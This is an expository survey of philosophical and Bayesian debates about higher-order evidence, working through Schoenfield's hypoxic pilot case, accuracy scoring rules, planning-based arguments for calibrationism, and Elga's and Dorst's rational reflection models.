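# Accuracy-based and Bayesian models of higher-order evidence

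## Higher-order evidence, reliability and accuracy

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has assessed other evidence. For example, a doctor who settles on a diagnosis and then realises that she has been awake for 36 hours has learned that her reasoning may be less reliable, though she has learned nothing new about the patient. First-order evidence, such as the patient's symptoms, bears directly on the question at issue. Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change a person's confidence in the original question, and by how much. Part of the dispute is mathematical, because the standard rule for learning from evidence and the standard way of scoring beliefs for accuracy both seem to support leaving that confidence unchanged, which many people find reckless.

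Much of the formal work centres on a case that Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, adapts from Adam Elga. Aisha is flying her plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials, gauges and maps give her a body of first-order evidence, E. She knows that E supports, to degree 0.99, either the claim that she has enough fuel (G) or the claim that she does not. After some complicated calculations, she concludes G, which is in fact what E supports. She then notices that she is at an altitude where pilots run a serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time. How confident should she now be in G?

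### Two answers

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Calibrationists think that Aisha's credence in G should drop to 0.5, because credence in one's own judgment should match that judgment's expected reliability, and hers is no more reliable than a coin toss. They accept that the gauges alone support 0.99 and that she read them correctly, but they think she has no good reason to be confident that she did. Schoenfield counts Elga, David Christensen, Paulina Sliwa, Sophie Horowitz and Katia Vavova among the calibrationists.

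The most persuasive case for lowering confidence concerns what the doubtful thinker may go on to do. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines solving a simple logic puzzle and then learning that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles almost always wrong without noticing anything. He thinks it would be unreasonable to bet heavily on the answer. If the conclusion had been a drug dose for a critical patient, he thinks it would be unacceptable to write the prescription without asking anyone to check it. He takes this to show that confidence should fall even for someone who happens to belong to the immune 20 percent. Undiminished confidence would also license strange reasoning. Aisha could argue that the gauges support G, that she concluded G, and that she must therefore be one of the pilots whom the altitude does not affect. A badly impaired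 pilot could argue the same thing with equal conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) notes that Aisha's reasoning looks dogmatic to anyone sympathetic to the calibrationist side.

Steadfasters say that Aisha should stay at 0.99. They argue that her oxygen supply has no effect on how much fuel is in the tank and the gauge readings have not changed, so news about her brain should not change her opinion about the tank. Schoenfield places Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Michael Titelbaum and Brian Weatherson in this camp, along with Thomas Kelly's early work on disagreement. Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson would let Aisha keep her confidence in G while doubting that her evidence supports it, but Titelbaum rejects that combination as irrational.

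Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* (2022) gives a strong but limited argument for steadfastness. Facts about how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion are plausibly necessary truths, like the fact that 23 times 17 is 391. Probability theory gives every necessary truth probability 1, whatever else one learns. So someone whose beliefs match her evidence perfectly can never get misleading evidence about what that evidence supports, and she has no need to become less confident. But Schwarz thinks that real people, who cannot meet this ideal, should ordinarily become less confident when they learn that they have probably made a mistake. He says the same of an ideal reasoner who has good reason to think she is not ideal. His argument therefore supports steadfastness only for ideal reasoners who know that they are ideal, and Aisha is not one of them.

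Schoenfield defends a form of calibrationism, but she rejects the argument that the steadfast answer is wrong because a hypoxic pilot cannot follow it. Aisha has learned only that she is at risk of hypoxia. She may not be hypoxic, and calibrationists want her to lower her credence even if her mind is working perfectly. A requirement can also apply to people who predictably fail to meet it. For example, a sports fan may know that wishful thinking or fear of disappointment always skews his forecasts a little, but those forecasts are still irrational.

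Some philosophers do not choose a single answer to the puzzle. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that words such as "ought" pick out different things in different contexts, so different answers are true in different contexts. Schoenfield's later papers use a looser label, defeatism, for the view that higher-order evidence of this kind should lower confidence, by whatever amount.

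### Unreliable or irrational

Aisha might be learning that her response to her evidence is unreliable, so that it tends to miss the truth, or that it is irrational, so that her evidence never supported it. Dorst (2020) draws this distinction in *Higher-Order Evidence*. A student who trusts a textbook full of fabrications, with no hint of the fraud, has rational but unreliable beliefs. Someone who blithely believes a crackpot's emailed predictions is irrational, even if the crackpot turns out to be able to see the future and the beliefs are therefore highly reliable.

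In the hypoxia case, E is an excellent guide to the fuel, so a pilot who misjudges what E supports will nearly always be wrong about the fuel as well. The distinction between these two errors matters more for choosing a model. A thinker's success rate is enough for a calculation that treats her as a measuring device, but not for a theory of rational uncertainty about what one's evidence supports (Dorst's own subject), because such a theory must specify which opinions are rational.

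### How a Bayesian treats a faulty instrument

Bayesians represent a rational person's credences as probabilities. Cr(A | B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true, and it equals Cr(A and B) divided by Cr(B). The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization, which requires that on learning B, a person's new credence in A equal their old Cr(A | B). Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that a café opens on Sundays, and credence 0.35 that it opens both on Sundays and on public holidays. Her credence that it opens on public holidays, given that it opens on Sundays, is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. If she then learns only that it opens on Sundays, her new credence that it opens on public holidays should be 0.7.

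This rule easily handles evidence that an instrument is faulty. Schoenfield (2025) gives an example in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. You have credence 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, the wall looks red, and your credence rises. Then someone tells you that your colour vision is defective, and that in these conditions you have only a 0.5 chance of judging correctly whether a wall is red. Your credence goes back to 0.5.

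The instrument model captures this by treating your visual judgment as the reading of a device. Let p be the prior credence in a claim, and let r be the reliability of the device: the probability that it gives a positive reading if the claim is true, and equally the probability that it gives a negative reading if the claim is false. After a positive reading, the credence in the claim should be

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

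The top line is the probability that the claim is true and the device correctly registers it. The bottom line adds the probability of a false alarm.

If the prior credence that a wall is red is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.8, then out of 100 walls, 50 are red and 40 of those look red, while 10 of the other 50 also look red. Of the 50 walls that look red, 40 are red, so the credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If the prior is instead 0.8 and the reliability is only 0.5, then 40 of the 80 red walls look red, and so do 10 of the other 20. Again 40 of the 50 red-looking walls are red, so the credence stays at its prior value of 0.8. An instrument that does no better than chance leaves every prior unchanged, so a prior of 0.4 would have stayed at 0.4. Someone who changed their credence because of a reading should therefore return to their prior if they learn that the instrument does no better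 than chance.

These figures also show a gap in the simplest statement of calibrationism. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether a person should treat her own judgments like thermometer readings, and he is the source of the much-discussed rule that one's credence in a conclusion should equal one's prior expected reliability about it. The instrument formula gives that result only when the prior is 0.5. With a reliability of 0.8 and a prior of 0.2, a positive reading raises the credence only to 0.5. So an estimate of how likely one is to be right on a particular occasion has to take account of how likely the claim was in the first place, as Yoaav Isaacs has argued. Schoenfield's 2025 version of the hypoxia case states the prior explicitly, giving the pilot a credence of 0.5 in having enough fuel before she looks at her gauges. If she had started at 0.8,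 a defeatist would presumably say she should return to 0.8.

### Why hypoxia is different

It is difficult to treat Aisha's reasoning as just another defective instrument when we ask what she should think before she takes off.

In the colour case, before you enter the room, you have a conditional credence of 0.5 that the wall is red, given that it looks red and that your colour vision is no better than chance. When you learn both of those things, your credence that the wall is red becomes 0.5.

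Now put Aisha at home on Sunday, with the flight due on Monday. Let H be the claim that her reasoning will be impaired on Monday. She thinks that if the gauges read as E describes, there is almost certainly enough fuel. Would supposing that she will also be short of oxygen make any difference? It would not, since the state of her brain on Monday has no bearing on what is in the tank given what the gauges show. So her Sunday credences are

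Cr(G | E) = Cr(G | E and H) = 0.99.

On Monday she learns E and H. If she conditionalizes, her credence in G becomes 0.99, as the steadfast view recommends. A calibrationist who thinks it should be 0.5 must say that she should depart from the credence she had assigned to G conditional on E and H.

Christensen described this mismatch in 2010, using a scientist who waits until Monday for the result of an experiment. On Sunday she is confident that her hypothesis is true if a certain result comes in, and she would be just as confident if she also supposed that somebody will slip a reasoning-impairing drug into her breakfast coffee. But Christensen thinks that if she learns on Monday that both things have happened, she should not be confident in the hypothesis. He then replaces the drug with a power surge that puts her measuring instrument out of calibration. In that case there is no mismatch,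 because she distrusts the result both when she supposes the surge on Sunday and when she learns of it on Monday.

A faulty instrument gives less reliable readings, so anyone who knows about the fault should discount them, whereas impaired reasoning leaves the readings as reliable as before. An observer on the ground who sees Aisha's gauges and knows about her altitude would have no reason to doubt that she has enough fuel. On Sunday, Aisha is in much the same position as that observer in relation to her Monday self.

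An ideal reasoner might avoid the problem by remembering on Monday what she had thought on Sunday. If Aisha recalled with certainty that she had assigned 0.99 on this very supposition, she might rely on that memory and ignore her present reasoning. Christensen rules this out by adding that the drug also distorts memories of earlier credences. If Aisha has evidence that the drug may have distorted her memory, she can no longer rely on it in this way, even if it is in fact unaffected.

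Christensen is more cautious about what the mismatch proves. By Monday the scientist has also learned what day it is, and therefore that the impairment threatens her *now*. Strictly speaking, her total evidence has grown by more than she supposed on Sunday, so Christensen withdrew his claim that such cases are counterexamples to conditionalization. He still sees a contrast worth explaining, because learning the date makes no difference in the power-surge case. Schoenfield later examined the suggestion about "now" in detail and argued that it does not rescue the calibrationist. It is also disputed whether a more thorough use of the instrument model could cover a person's own reasoning. The model yields the calibrationist's figure only if E by itself leaves Aisha undecided about G, but the story stipulates that E strongly supports G.

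### Scoring a credence for accuracy

The second piece of formal theory measures how close a credence comes to the truth. One common measure gives a credence of c in a claim the score

1 − (1 − c)² if the claim is true, and 1 − c² if the claim is false.

The best possible score is 1, for full confidence in a true claim or no confidence in a false one. A credence of 0.99 scores 0.9999 if the claim is true and 0.0199 if it is false, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way.

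A person who does not know whether a claim is true cannot work out her actual score. She can work out its expected accuracy, which is the average of the possible scores, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. Consider someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain. By her own lights, the expected score of that credence is

(0.7 × 0.91) + (0.3 × 0.51) = 0.79.

Switching to either 0.8 or 0.6 would give her an expected score of 0.78, and switching to 0.99 would give about 0.706. In general, for someone with credence p, the expected score of adopting credence c is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The last term lowers the score whenever c differs from p, so her own credence always has the highest expected score.

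A measure with this property is strictly proper, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any alternative. Some plausible-looking measures are not strictly proper. If the score were simply 1 minus the distance from the truth, the person at 0.7 would expect 0.58 from keeping her credence and 0.7 from declaring herself certain of rain, so she would expect to score better by exaggerating. Schoenfield's 2018 argument assumes strict propriety but no particular measure, so it does not depend on the squares used here.

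Strict propriety turns Christensen's mismatch into a problem about accuracy. On Sunday, supposing E and H, Aisha has credence 0.99 in G, so she expects 0.99 to score better on Monday than 0.5 or any other number a calibrationist might propose. Making the comparison on Monday helps neither side, because a pilot whose credence is then 0.5 or 0.99 expects her own credence to score best. Anyone giving an accuracy argument has to specify the standpoint from which they compare the two responses. They also have to specify what they are scoring, since Schoenfield argues that successfully carrying out a plan for forming beliefs and merely adopting it can have very different expected results.

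## Conforming to a plan and making a plan

Comparing the steadfast and calibrationist answers for accuracy requires scoring a whole policy for responding to evidence. An update procedure is a policy that assigns a set of credences to each thing a person might learn. Before learning whether a café opens on Sundays, someone might settle on a procedure that gives her credence 0.7 that it opens on public holidays if the answer is yes, and 0.2 if the answer is no. She conforms to this procedure if she ends up with the credence it assigns to whatever she learns. The expected accuracy of conforming is the accuracy score she expects those credences to get, judged before she learns anything.

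### The day before the flight

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006) that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy on any strictly proper accuracy measure. A procedure gives the same credences in every state where the person learns the same thing, so choosing a procedure means choosing one set of credences for each thing she might learn. For the states where she learns that the café opens on Sundays, she calculates expected scores using her present credences given that it opens on Sundays. Because the measure is strictly proper, these conditional credences have a higher expected score than any others. She should therefore want to have them if she learns that it opens on Sundays, as conditionalization requires.

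The proof depends on two conditions, which Schoenfield states separately. The person must be certain that exactly one of the things she might learn is true, so that they form a partition. She must also be certain that whatever she learns will be true. Together these conditions ensure that she will learn a claim in exactly the states where it is true. Greaves and Wallace also exclude the "truth rule", which assigns credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. This rule would score perfectly, but following it would require her to respond to information she does not have.

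Suppose for simplicity that Aisha will learn on Monday whether the gauges read as E describes and whether her reasoning is impaired that day, which gives four possibilities. Both of the theorem's conditions hold on Sunday, so she should then expect conditionalizing to be the most accurate procedure. If she learns E and that she is impaired, conditionalizing gives the steadfast answer of 0.99. By her Sunday credences, that answer has an expected score of 0.990, compared with 0.75 for an answer of 0.5.

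A calibrationist might complain that the steadfast rule is as unfair as the truth rule. Schoenfield thinks there is an important difference, because the truth rule gives different instructions to people with the same evidence, while the steadfast rule requires Aisha to respond only to evidence she has.

### Learning that I am impaired now

Christensen's point that on Monday Aisha learns "I am impaired now" suggests a possible way around the problem. Philosophers call such a claim self-locating, because its truth depends on who is thinking it or when. Schoenfield compares ordinary claims to the entries in an encyclopedia of everything that ever happens. A reader might learn from the encyclopedia that Aisha was hypoxic on a certain Monday, but not what day it is now.

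A calibrationist can then say that Aisha's Sunday credence in G, given E and "I am impaired now", is already 0.5. If she learns exactly that on Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in G will be 0.5. Conditionalizing on self-locating claims sometimes goes wrong. For example, someone who is certain that it is now 2:30 and conditionalizes on its being 2:31 ends up believing both. But Darren Bradley has argued that conditionalizing is appropriate when a person discovers something she did not know, rather than just keeping up with the time, and Aisha does seem to make such a discovery.

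Schoenfield grants the calibrationist the Sunday credence of 0.5 and argues that the escape still fails. Suppose it is Sunday and I think that if the café is open today, it probably opens on public holidays too. Tomorrow I may learn "the café is open today", but that will be about Monday and may be no evidence about holidays. The two claims have the same wording but concern different days. Greaves and Wallace's second condition must therefore specify a time. When the person evaluates the procedure, she must be certain that if she later learns a claim, that claim is true *at the time of evaluation*. Aisha does not satisfy this condition, because learning "I am impaired now" on Monday would not show that she was impaired on Sunday.

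Schoenfield's generalized theorem covers such cases. If a person is certain that she will learn exactly one claim from some set, the most accurate procedure is to respond to learning X by conditionalizing on the fact that she learned X. The proof works as before, because the facts about what she learns form a partition even when the claims themselves do not. For Aisha, the relevant fact is that on Monday she learns "E, and I am impaired now". If she learns only truths, this happens exactly when E is true and she is impaired on Monday. Her Sunday credence in G given that fact is 0.99, so the procedure again gives the steadfast answer.

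Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, illustrates a drawback of the generalized rule with an old sceptical case. You open your eyes and seem to see a hand. On one view of evidence, if there is a hand, you learn that there is one, but if a demon is deceiving you, you learn only that you seem to see one. Conditionalizing on the fact that you learned *only* this would make you certain that the demon is deceiving you. Zendejas Medina replies that a rational person has to carry out her earlier plan for the case where the evidence is true, but not her plan for the case where she has learned it. This reply does not obviously help the calibrationist, because if Aisha learns E and that she is impaired on Monday, conditionalizing on either the evidence or the fact that she learned it gives 0.99.

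Topey (2022) makes a more direct challenge in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*, arguing that a Bayesian can be a calibrationist after all. The paper uses a minimal constraint on how self-locating beliefs should change over time to give an accuracy-based case for calibrationism. Topey's *Best Laid Plans* says that Schoenfield's formula for the expected accuracy of a procedure gives the wrong results once self-locating claims are involved. If that is right, her generalized theorem does not rule out this defense of calibrationism, and calibrationists need not follow Schoenfield in changing the standard by which we judge procedures.

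### From following to planning

Schoenfield compares two holiday plans. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but *planning* one would probably lead to a week of moping at home, while planning to go camping would probably lead to camping. So the moon plan is better to conform to but worse to make. Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015) gives a more everyday example. Someone who always runs half an hour late and wants to leave at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10.

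The same can happen with plans about what to believe. Suppose Aisha plans to be steadfast. She intends to put 0.99 in whichever answer the gauges support, but she will have to work out which answer that is, and pilots at her altitude get it right only half the time. Schoenfield assumes that Aisha will then put 0.99 in whatever she judges. Half the time this gives her 0.99 in the truth, and half the time 0.99 in a falsehood. The expected score of making the plan is

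(0.5 × 0.9999) + (0.5 × 0.0199) = 0.510.

If she plans to calibrate, she will have credence 0.5 in each answer and score 0.75 whichever is correct. If she plans to compromise by putting credence 0.7 in whichever answer she judges correct, her expected score is 0.71.

Calibrating has the highest expected score on every strictly proper measure. If Aisha's judgment is correct with probability *r* and she puts credence *x* in it, the expected score of her plan is *r* times the score for having credence *x* in a truth, plus (1 − *r*) times the score for having credence *x* in a falsehood. Someone with credence *r* in a claim would use the same sum to evaluate a credence of *x* in it. Strict propriety means that the sum is highest when *x* equals *r*. So a pilot who expects to be right 80 percent of the time should plan to put credence 0.8 in her judgment. That plan has an expected score of 0.84,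 compared with 0.804 for a plan to put credence 0.99 in it.

| Credence | Conforming: credence goes to the answer E supports | Planning: judgment right 50% of the time | Planning: judgment right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.510 | 0.804 |
| 0.8 | 0.954 | 0.660 | 0.840 |
| 0.7 | 0.906 | 0.710 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The 0.510 depends on the assumption about what a failed steadfast plan leads to. Aisha might instead realise that she cannot tell which answer the gauges support, give up, and stay at her initial credence of 0.5. Schoenfield accepts in a footnote that planning to be steadfast would then score exactly as well as planning to calibrate, but she thinks it would be misleading to present it as a rival plan, since it would lead to the same credence.

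She also assumes that hypoxia will not stop Aisha from calibrating. This is plausible when calibrating means adopting a credence of 0.5, because reading an altimeter and suspending judgment are much easier than calculating a fuel range.

The planning standard has an odd consequence, which Schoenfield accepts in her 2015 paper. Suppose Aisha has lowered her credence to 0.5 and someone offers her a pill that would give her whatever credence the gauges alone support. She should take it, because it would almost certainly give her a high credence in the truth, and she could then fly on to Hawaii or turn back accordingly. So a calibrationist must sometimes prefer the credence that part of her evidence supports to the one that all of it supports. Schoenfield suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make.

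### Base rates

The result that one should plan for *x* to equal *r* compares only plans that put a fixed credence in whatever the pilot concludes. Such plans ignore how probable the claim was beforehand. Suppose that before looking at her gauges Aisha had credence 0.8 that she had enough fuel, and that her judgment is no better than a coin toss. Calibrating to 0.5 scores 0.75. If she plans to ignore her judgment and stay at 0.8, her expected score is

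(0.8 × 0.96) + (0.2 × 0.36) = 0.84.

Matching reliability also falls short when her judgment is informative. With a prior of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.8, putting credence 0.8 in whatever she judges scores 0.84, which is no better than ignoring her judgment. Under the instrument formula, her credence in having enough fuel becomes about 0.94 if she judges that she has enough and 0.5 if she judges that she does not. Planning to follow the formula scores about 0.88.

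Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, which is interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition was beforehand. The figures above support his charge against the general rule that credence should match reliability. They are less of a problem for Schoenfield's method, since comparing plans by their expected results also favours the plan that takes the prior into account. Her answer for Aisha still holds if Aisha started at 0.5, as the footnote about giving up assumes.

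White's comparison between thinkers and thermometers raises a further worry. If a person's credence depends only on her conclusion and her reliability, the evidence she was reasoning about seems to play no role. To give it one, a calibrationist could set the person's credence in the answer that the evidence supports, rather than in her own conclusion, to match her reliability. Schoenfield separates these two versions in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015), and she thinks that the second has trouble with cases like this one. I conclude from weather data that tomorrow will be sunny, and then learn that my conclusions from such data are nearly always the reverse of what the data support. My reliability is close to zero, so the second version requires a very low credence in whatever the data support, which is probably rain, even though I now have good reason to expect rain. The planning argument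 concerns how confident a person should be in her own judgment, so it supports the first version and leaves White's worry unanswered.

### Does the distinction make a difference?

Robert Steel's *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It* (2018) defends a position close to Schoenfield's. Steel thinks that in deciding what to believe, we should take account of evidence that we will fail at what we try, so we should not try to conditionalize when we have good evidence that we will fail badly.

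In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey argues that both philosophers have misdiagnosed their disagreement with Greaves and Wallace. Topey calls a rule *available* to an agent who can reasonably be certain that she will conform to it if she commits to it. Greaves and Wallace compare only available rules, which excludes the truth rule. But they count every rule that depends only on evidence as available, because they are thinking of an ideal agent who knows she has no cognitive limitations.

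Topey proves that the best plan for an agent to follow is always the best plan for that same agent to make. When a rule is available, the agent expects to succeed in following it, so planning to follow it has the same expected accuracy as following it. The best available rule to follow is therefore also the best available rule to plan to follow. When a rule is unavailable, the agent expects that if she plans to follow it, she will do something else, perhaps something partly random. But that other pattern of behaviour is available to her, since she can produce it by trying to follow the original rule. Planning to follow the unavailable rule therefore cannot have higher expected accuracy than planning to follow the best available one.

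If steadfastness is available to Aisha, planning to be steadfast scores 0.990, the same as being steadfast, and steadfastness does better than calibrating on both standards. If it is unavailable, planning it leads her to put 0.99 credence in whatever she judges, which scores 0.510. But then we should also exclude steadfastness from the rules we consider her following, and calibrating does better on both standards. According to Topey, Schoenfield gets two answers because she pictures a pilot who is sure to succeed in the first calculation and one who will probably fail in the second. The underlying dispute is about how ideal an agent a theory of rationality should describe.

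A defender of Schoenfield or Steel could accept all this and still argue for the less ideal agent. Greaves and Wallace's agent is certain that her reasoning is flawless, so she can never be in Aisha's position, and a theory of how to respond to higher-order evidence has to cover people who can. In her 2015 paper, Schoenfield suggests how to choose the right level of idealization. She imagines a perfectly rational planner with no experience of the world who chooses a plan for each possible body of evidence. The planner does not know what any particular pilot can do, but she can use whatever the evidence includes about the pilot's abilities. A pilot whose mind is working perfectly would therefore get the same advice as an impaired one with the same evidence. Topey is sympathetic to this and thinks even a perfect reasoner could have reason to doubt that she is perfect.

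This defence gives up the claim that the calibrationist answer comes from judging plans by the results of making them. It also needs a limit, because Schoenfield's sports fan, whose forecasts she calls irrational, might do best with a plan that allows for some wishful thinking. Topey infers that Schoenfield must have a partly idealized agent in mind. Steel seems not to idealize at all, and so would find it harder to call the fan irrational.

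A defender could also question whether an agent can always commit to whatever she would end up doing. The person who is always late will leave at 10:30 if she plans to leave at 10, but at 11 if she plans to leave at 10:30. Topey would say that leaving at 10:30 is available to her, because she can bring it about by aiming for 10. Someone who thinks committing to a plan means intending what the plan says would disagree. This reply blocks the general proof, but it is little help in Aisha's case, because she can calibrate simply by intending to.

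### Plans that go wrong in other ways

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) drop the restriction to available rules. They let a person plan to follow any rule, including the truth rule, and score the plan by what she expects to happen if she tries to follow it. One of their examples is an unmarked clock whose single pointer has twelve possible positions. When you look at it, your guess is equally likely to be right, one position too early or one too late. On a natural view, when the pointer is at 10, your evidence is that it is at 9, 10 or 11. Each position provides different evidence, so conditionalizing on the fact that you have this evidence would make you certain of the exact position. Schoenfield's generalized theorem favours conforming to this procedure, but if you planned to follow it, you would be certain of the wrong position two times out of three. The best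 plan is to conditionalize on the evidence itself and divide your credence equally among the three positions.

In other cases the best plan does not involve conditionalizing on anything. Suppose you are waiting in a café, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be an old friend or a stranger who looks like her. If it is your friend, you always recognise her. If it is the stranger, you mistake her for your friend half the time, and you cannot tell that you are guessing. So when you take the person to be your friend, you are right two thirds of the time. You should therefore plan to have credence 2/3 that it is your friend when it is, and to be certain that it is a stranger when it is a stranger. Going from 1/2 to 2/3 does not make you certain of anything new, as conditionalizing on new evidence would.

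Isaacs and Russell's last case matters most for Schoenfield, because it drops her assumption that people can carry out a moderate plan. A man's brother has a 90 percent chance of getting into music college if he wins a competition and a 10 percent chance if he loses. The man is so anxious that his credence that his brother will get in can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If he aims for 0.8 or more, he ends up certain. After a win, becoming certain is better than staying at 0.5 on the squared-error score, with an expected score of 0.9 against 0.75. On a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, 0.5 is better because the penalty for certainty in a falsehood is unlimited. Schoenfield's argument does not depend on a particular measure because she assumes that the pilot can reach whatever credence the calibrating plan requires. If hypoxia interfered with that too, the best plan could depend on how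 we measure accuracy.

Another difficulty arises when adopting a belief changes the facts. Schoenfield considers someone whose evidence entails a claim, but who knows that if she believes its negation, God will make all her other beliefs true. The most accurate plan might be to believe the negation, which seems irrational. Schoenfield replies that this problem affects accuracy arguments generally. Carr argues that existing accuracy arguments about updating assume a form of consequentialism, the view that we should judge beliefs by their results, and suggests that a non-consequentialist version could leave room for rational modesty.

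Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, thinks that such cases show a problem with using plans to justify conditionalization at all. In one example, she is buying a salamander, either red or spotted, and will choose whichever colour you believe she has chosen. If you are undecided, she will toss a coin. When you learn only that the pet is a salamander, 0.5 in each colour seems rational. But if you carried out a plan to be certain that it is red, she would choose a red one and your credence would be perfectly accurate. If we judge a plan by its results when it is carried out, we have to take into account that the planner has learned the evidence and adopted the planned credence. If we also assume that the credence is rational, as Horowitz thinks we could, a planner would always ignore evidence that it is not. Schoenfield recommends judging plans by the results of attempting them,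 which moves even further from conditionalization.

Horowitz therefore defends conditionalization as a disposition, which we can assess from the outside. Someone who thinks lizards are green may be disposed to believe that the pet is green on learning that it is a lizard. This response to what she has learned makes sense by her own lights, and she does not have to respond to facts about her situation that she has not learned. This defense does not give the calibrationist the result she wants, since a pilot who conditionalizes would still be highly confident that she has enough fuel. Horowitz concludes that anyone who thinks a response is rational only if we could endorse it in advance may have reason to worry about conditionalization.

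## Uncertainty about what the evidence supports

The accuracy arguments treat Aisha's problem as one of reliability. Many philosophers instead say that when she learns she may be short of oxygen, she should become unsure which credence in G her evidence makes rational. To model this, a Bayesian needs a bridge principle, a rule that ties a person's credence in a claim to her opinions about which credence in it is rational. The obvious rule, to defer to whatever credence is rational, is incompatible with uncertainty about which credence that is.

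### The unmarked clock

An unmarked clock like the one in Isaacs and Russell's example illustrates the trouble. Timothy Williamson invented the puzzle, and Elga's *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013) develops a version in which a minute hand moves in one-minute jumps and you can't tell neighbouring minutes apart. If the hand is at 17, you should divide your credence equally among 16, 17 and 18. If it is at 18, you should divide it among 17, 18 and 19, and so on round the dial. (Elga reserves one percent for positions further away, which makes no difference here.) Suppose you know all this and the hand is at 17. Since you can't tell whether it is at 16, 17 or 18, you also can't tell which of three sets of credences is rational for you.

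Elga calls simple deference Rational Reflection. If P is your own set of credences and P′ is a set that might be the rational one, the rule requires, for any claim A,

P(A | P′ is rational) = P′(A).

Let P′ be the credences that are rational when the hand is at 17, and let A be the claim that the hand is at 17. P′ is rational only if the hand is at 17, so the left side is 1. But P′ assigns A a credence of only 1/3, so the right side is 1/3.

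The conflict also arises without clocks. If A is the claim that P′ is rational, the left side is again 1, so P′ must assign probability 1 to A. The same holds for every set of credences that you think might be rational, so anyone who obeys the rule must be certain that rationality requires certainty about which credences are rational. Elga finds this implausible. He imagines Bill, a perfectly rational pilot, who hears from ground control that there is a 99 percent chance that thin air will soon make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. Bill's air stays normal, but until ground control tells him so, he would be overconfident if he were sure that his credences were perfectly rational.

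Elga's repair starts from the case of someone with several advisers who does not know which of them is the true expert. Given that Sherlock is the expert, she should not simply copy Sherlock's credences, because Sherlock may not know that he is the expert. She should adopt the credences that Sherlock would have if he found out. New Rational Reflection applies the same idea to rational credences:

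P(A | P′ is rational) = P′(A | P′ is rational).

In the clock case both sides are now 1.

The person at the clock still seems irrational, because she thinks her credence is probably too high and certainly not too low. She is sure that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, but if it is at 16 or 18, the rational credence in that claim is only 2/3. Elga compares her with Pangloss, who is 99 percent confident that some peace talks will succeed while admitting that he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Pangloss is irrational because he would stay at about 99 percent even supposing that the rational credence was 66 percent. The person at the clock also stays confident on that supposition, but she has a good reason, because if the rational credence is 2/3, the hand must be at 16 or 18, and her claim is true.

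McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents are subject only to random error, never systematic error, and that Elga and Christensen ignore this when they use the clock against Rational Reflection. Even if McCutcheon is right about the clock, Elga's general proof does not use the example. A defender of simple deference would also have to say that Bill should be certain he got lucky.

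### Confidence without support

Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, offers a general way to build models of this kind. The paper appeared in the 2019 collection *Higher-Order Evidence: New Essays*, edited by Mattias Skipper and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen. Dorst asks how a person's total evidence constrains both her opinion about a claim and her opinion about which opinion is rational. He avoids asking how separate bodies of first-order and higher-order evidence combine, because he finds that question confusing. His models list the possibilities and assign to each one the credences that would be rational if it were actual.

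In one example, a pilot is wondering whether 10,000 feet is a safe altitude. She knows that the rational credence is either 0.7 or 0.6, but because of possible hypoxia she doesn't know which. There are four possibilities:

| Safe? | Rational credence in "safe" | Probability, if 0.7 is rational | Probability, if 0.6 is rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
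| No | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Suppose 0.7 is in fact rational. Then she should have credence 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 that it is rational, and 0.25 that 0.6 is. If she learned that 0.7 was rational, her credence in "safe" should rise to 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If she learned that 0.6 was rational, it should fall to 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Dorst suggests that 0.8 and 0.4 are what her first-order evidence might support, because they are the credences she would have without her doubts about the evidence. Her actual credence is their average, weighted by her credences of 0.75 and 0.25: (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.7. This averaging holds in exactly those models that satisfy New Rational Reflection.

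Many philosophers think that a person's opinions should agree with her view of which opinions are rational, and they call a failure of this kind epistemic akrasia. A natural way to make the requirement precise is to say that her credence should equal the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be the rational one. Dorst shows, building on a result by Dov Samet, that nobody who knows she must meet this requirement can have rational doubts about what is rational. For example, you might be 50 percent confident that your own credences are the rational ones and 50 percent confident that Selena's are, while Selena is 90 percent confident in hers. The rational credence that Selena is the rational one is then 0.9 if she is and 0.5 if you are, so you expect it to be 0.7, although your own credence is 0.5. You are not making a mistake, because the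 rational credence is 0.1 below the truth value of 1 if Selena is rational but 0.5 above the truth value of 0 if you are, and these errors do not cancel out.

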